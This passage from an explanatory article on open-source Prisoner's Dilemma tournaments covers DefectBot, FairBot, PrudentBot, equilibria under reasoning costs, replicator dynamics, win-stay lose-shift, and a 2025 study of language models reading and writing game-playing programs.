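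The prize for first place also gave entrants a reason to lower their opponents' scores, which they wouldn't have in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where only your own payoff matters. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit. Quinn expected to get only 1 point from such an opponent anyway, and the delay reduced the opponent's score from 1 to 0.

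### DefectBot in iterated tournaments

DefectBot did much worse in an iterated tournament that LessWrong had run two years earlier. *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory* announced the tournament and its rules. A program could see the earlier turns of its current match but not its opponent's code or identity. Matches lasted 100 turns, with payoffs of T=7, R=4, P=1 and S=0 per turn.

DefectBot was the most popular choice, making up four of the 25 entries. The organiser counted these four as one program. Nobody submitted CooperateBot. With a random player added, there were 22 programs, so each played 21 matches.

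DefectBot drew one match and won the other 20. It can't lose a match, because a player who defects never gets fewer points in a turn than their opponent. But the tournament scored players on total points rather than wins, and DefectBot finished with 3,174, well below the average of about 7,200 for variants of Tit for Tat. Even the random player did better.

The scores in a single 100-turn match explain the result. Against Tit for Tat, DefectBot gets 7 points in the first turn and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 106. Two programs that cooperate throughout get 400 each.

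In a second stage, the organiser started with 90 copies of each program and let the successful ones multiply. DefectBot was extinct by the sixth generation. The winner of both stages was a variant of Tit for Tat that permanently stopped cooperating with uncooperative opponents and defected in the last two turns.

The two tournaments differ in how hard it is to punish a defector. In a repeated game, a program only has to record its opponent's last move. In a one-shot game, it has to predict its opponent's move from the code, which few of the 2013 entrants did reliably. DefectBot's naivety is therefore less of a handicap when its opponents are bad at predicting behaviour from code.

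However, repetition doesn't make unresponsive opponents easy to exploit. One entry in the iterated tournament estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate when the entry itself cooperated and when it defected. It also scored less than the random player, because it lost more points by experimenting than it gained from what it learned.

In a later iterated tournament, programs could simulate their opponents. One entrant wrote code to recognise opponents that didn't simulate anyone and then find the highest-scoring way to play against them. There were only three such opponents, and the entrant concluded that plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well. The tournament's only DefectBot did badly.

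### When checking an opponent has a price

Apart from the time limit, none of these tournaments penalised programs for reading their opponents. But reading takes effort, and CooperateBot and DefectBot don't do it. A simple model shows how much they gain by avoiding that effort.

Suppose programs play one-shot matches with the usual payoffs (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), and each program receives a small penalty ε for every level of reasoning in its code. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, so they receive no penalty. FairBot has depth 1 and a penalty of ε. PrudentBot has depth 2, because its second search must prove something about what other searches can prove, so its penalty is 2ε.

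The best reply to each program is now as follows:

| Opponent | Best reply | Payoff | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 5 | PrudentBot gets 5 − 2ε |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 | FairBot gets 1 − ε |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 3 | FairBot gets 3 − ε |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 3 − ε | PrudentBot gets 3 − 2ε |

When checking the opponent's program carries a penalty, two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. FairBot can't be exploited, so you do better against it by submitting CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without the penalty. But the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot. The only equilibrium in which each player submits one program for certain is therefore mutual defection.

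This looks like bad news for cooperation. But players can also choose their programs at random, and then there are two more equilibria (for any ε below 1/3):

| Equilibrium | Shares | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | DefectBot 100% | 1 |
| Mostly defect | DefectBot 1 − ε/2, FairBot ε/2 | 1 |
| Mostly cooperate | CooperateBot ε/2, FairBot 1 − 5ε/6, PrudentBot ε/3 | 3 − ε |

If ε is 0.12, the third equilibrium consists of 6% CooperateBots, 90% FairBots and 4% PrudentBots. Every program averages 2.88 points, the same as two FairBots get when they play each other.

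CooperateBot survives in this equilibrium because its average score equals FairBot's. It saves 0.12 points per match by not checking its opponent, but loses the same amount on average because it gets 0 points instead of 3 against PrudentBot, which it meets in 4% of matches.

PrudentBot's second search lowers its score by 0.12 points relative to FairBot's, but PrudentBot makes this up by gaining 2 extra points in the 6% of matches where it meets a CooperateBot. The PrudentBots also keep the CooperateBots from becoming common. DefectBots remain absent because one that joined the population would average only 1.24 points.

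A population of only FairBots would not be stable. CooperateBots would spread because they don't spend resources on the check, until there were enough of them for DefectBots to invade. Danielson defended reciprocal cooperators on similar grounds, but he expected them to eliminate unconditional cooperators. Here a few CooperateBots remain, because without them no agent would have a reason to run the second search.

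The third equilibrium still holds when players can submit any modal agent, as long as ε is small. To do better, a program would have to match PrudentBot's results at a depth of 1, but no modal agent of that depth cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

A population doesn't settle at this equilibrium, though, because shares that are slightly off spiral away from it. CooperateBots spread among FairBots, PrudentBots spread by exploiting the CooperateBots, and FairBots then replace the PrudentBots because they use fewer resources. In simulations with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a small ε, almost every starting mixture went round this cycle indefinitely. The population consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time, and DefectBots stayed rare.

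The model unrealistically deducts as much from FairBot's payoff for checking CooperateBot's single line as for checking a complicated opponent. If the deduction were smaller for simple programs, a FairBot that met many CooperateBots would lose less, and CooperateBot would have less of an advantage over it.

### Eight programs and 21 equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues studied populations of programs without a price on reasoning. Their payoffs are T=3, R=2, P=0 and S=−1, so a cooperator loses a point when its opponent defects. They used eight programs, and took some of the programs in their wider study from the 2013 tournament. This is how each of the eight acts in three of its matches:

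| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| DupocBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| DBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| EBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
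| OBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

DupocBot is FairBot with a limited search. TitForTatBot has a misleading name, since there are no earlier rounds to copy. In all eight matches, it treats its opponent as that opponent treats CooperateBot, so it behaves like an observer program. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against every other program, as Quinn's program did.

Duclaux and colleagues then looked for every equilibrium in which players choose among these programs, possibly at random. They found 21 extreme equilibria, which are roughly the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. These fall into three connected groups.

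In the first group, both players always cooperate and get 2 points each. The second group contains a single symmetric equilibrium, in which players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, cooperate with each other in 11 out of 18 matches, and average 1.5 points. In the third group, both players always defect and get 0 points.

The payoffs imply that the shares in the second group are 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot. CooperateBot survives there because EBot, the only program that exploits it, is rare. EBot stays rare because OBot exploits it.

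DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. We can see where this figure comes from by asking which programs could profitably enter a mixture of CooperateBots, TitForTatBots and DupocBots, where everyone gets 2 points:

- DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two. It does no better than the rest as long as CooperateBots make up at most 2/3 of the mixture.
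- OBot gets 2 points from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot. If 2/3 are CooperateBots, it does no better than the rest as long as TitForTatBots make up at most 2/9.

Together that is 8/9 of the mixture, so at least 1/9 must be DupocBot. A large majority of the programs in a fully cooperative equilibrium can therefore be exploitable, as long as a small minority defects against the exploiters.

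### Which equilibrium a population reaches

An equilibrium may exist without any population reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations using replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows whenever it scores above the population's average. They started from random mixtures of the eight programs, and every simulated population ended up fully cooperative.

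The starting mixture affected only which programs survived. In some populations DupocBot was the only one left, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

CooperateBot lasts because replicator dynamics compare each program with the others present. Once the exploiters have gone, every match among the survivors ends in mutual cooperation and every program gets 2 points. DupocBot could get 3 points from CooperateBot instead of 2, but the other survivors also get only 2, so DupocBot doesn't fall behind.

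Nothing in the model keeps the number of CooperateBots down at this stage, and it matters when an exploiter returns. Suppose 1% of the population are now DefectBots, and the rest are CooperateBots and DupocBots:

| CooperateBots | DupocBots | CooperateBot gets | DupocBot gets | DefectBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.49 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.70 |

In the first population, the DefectBots die out. In the second, they spread at first, and the shares of both other programs fall. CooperateBot's share falls faster because it always scores less than DupocBot while any DefectBots are present. Once CooperateBots are less than twice as common as DupocBots, DefectBot also scores less than DupocBot, and its share starts to fall relative to DupocBot's. The DefectBots eventually disappear, leaving fewer CooperateBots relative to DupocBots than before.

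This recovery happens only if the population starts with some DupocBots. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can each invade a population made up only of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. None of the eight programs does better than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

### How far the result depends on the list of programs

Duclaux and colleagues kept their list of programs short because adding a strictly dominated program, one that always scores less than some alternative, leaves the equilibria unchanged. They also repeated the analysis with three other lists. The equilibria fell into the same three groups each time. Every population became fully cooperative with all but one of the lists, and 97.5% did with the remaining list, which had ten programs.

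The outcomes of some matches also depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main results assume that the relevant short proofs don't exist. If they do, 95.9% of populations starting from the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

However, CooperateBot's survival beside DupocBot owes something to what is missing from the eight. Under the main assumption, none of them gets 3 points from CooperateBot and also gets DupocBot to cooperate, which is what PrudentBot is for. Suppose PrudentBot entered a population of CooperateBots, DupocBots and TitForTatBots:

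- If the short proofs exist, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and exploits CooperateBot. It gains 1 point per CooperateBot compared with the others, but loses 2 per TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot punishes it for exploiting CooperateBot. It therefore spreads if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.
- If the short proofs don't exist, PrudentBot and DupocBot defect against each other. PrudentBot then scores points only against CooperateBots, and spreads only if they make up more than two thirds of the population.

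So a population with no observers would not spare CooperateBot for long if PrudentBot worked as intended. With enough observers, it would.

The results also assume that every program can read its opponent perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each program only probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if its opponent was sufficiently likely to be one it would choose to cooperate with, and a setting they call caution determined how likely that had to be. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed.

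When transparency is 0, a program learns nothing about its opponent, so its action can't depend on what the opponent does. Every program therefore faces an unresponsive opponent and should defect.

Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. When programs had to be at least 80% sure and received information about how their opponents behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when programs had to be 50% sure, and full transparency when they had to be certain. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

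### Win-stay, lose-shift

In repeated games, a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift keeps unconditional cooperators rare without players having to read each other's code. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that it did better than Tit for Tat in evolutionary simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players sometimes made mistakes. A player who follows the rule repeats their last action after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S), so they cooperate if both players did the same thing in the last round and defect otherwise.

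A win-stay player and an unconditional cooperator cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If the win-stay player defects by accident, it gets 5 points, treats this as a win and keeps defecting. If the cooperator defects by accident, the win-stay player gets 0, switches to defection, gets 5 in the next round and keeps defecting. The next mistake by either side restores cooperation.

If mistakes are rare and equally likely at all times, the two players spend about half their rounds in each state. With the usual payoffs, the win-stay player averages 4 points per round and the cooperator 1.5. Tit for Tat goes back to cooperating after a mistake, so it averages close to 3 and does not stop unconditional cooperators from spreading. Nowak and Sigmund argued that their spread through a Tit for Tat population then allows defectors to invade.

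Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers well from mistakes when it plays against itself. After one player defects by accident, both defect once, and then both cooperate again.

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against DefectBot. A player using it who gets 1 point for mutual defection counts this as a loss and switches to cooperation, then gets 0 and switches back. The player averages 0.5 points per round, while DefectBot averages 3. So the strategy exploits CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, but it can be exploited. It finished outside the top five in LessWrong's first iterated tournament, which had no unconditional cooperators for it to exploit.

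### Programs written by language models

Almost all of the programs so far were written by people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs.

In their first test, they took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. To stop models from relying on familiar names, they also ran versions with the comments and class names removed, and versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

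The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time with the class names removed and 84% with every name replaced. Some of the other models did poorly unless they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, rose from 40% to 80% when it did. The models were less accurate on strategies that randomise.

An observer program needs this skill to work out how you would treat CooperateBot. An error rate of 12% would make observers less effective, because they would punish some programs that spare CooperateBot and reward some that exploit it. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

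In the second part of the study, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs that played each other in ten matches of ten rounds, with the usual payoffs. After each match, the copies could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

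All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type, which the other two exploited moderately. Unlike CooperateBot, the cooperative programs often included defences against whatever the opponent had done before, which may be why the others couldn't exploit them more. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population, the purely cooperative and purely deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

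These pairings don't show how the model's programs would treat an opponent that ignores them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier benchmark, MLGym, in which models write programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that act at random. DefectBot is the best program for that task, so the task can't test whether a model distinguishes unresponsive opponents from responsive ones.

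In the first match, the programs often inspected the opponent's code while playing. In later matches they did this much less, and the model moved towards simple variants of Tit for Tat that respond only to the opponent's past moves. Over ten rounds, plain Tit for Tat scores 9 points against DefectBot, one short of the maximum of 10. Against CooperateBot it scores 30, while a program that read the code and defected throughout would score 50.
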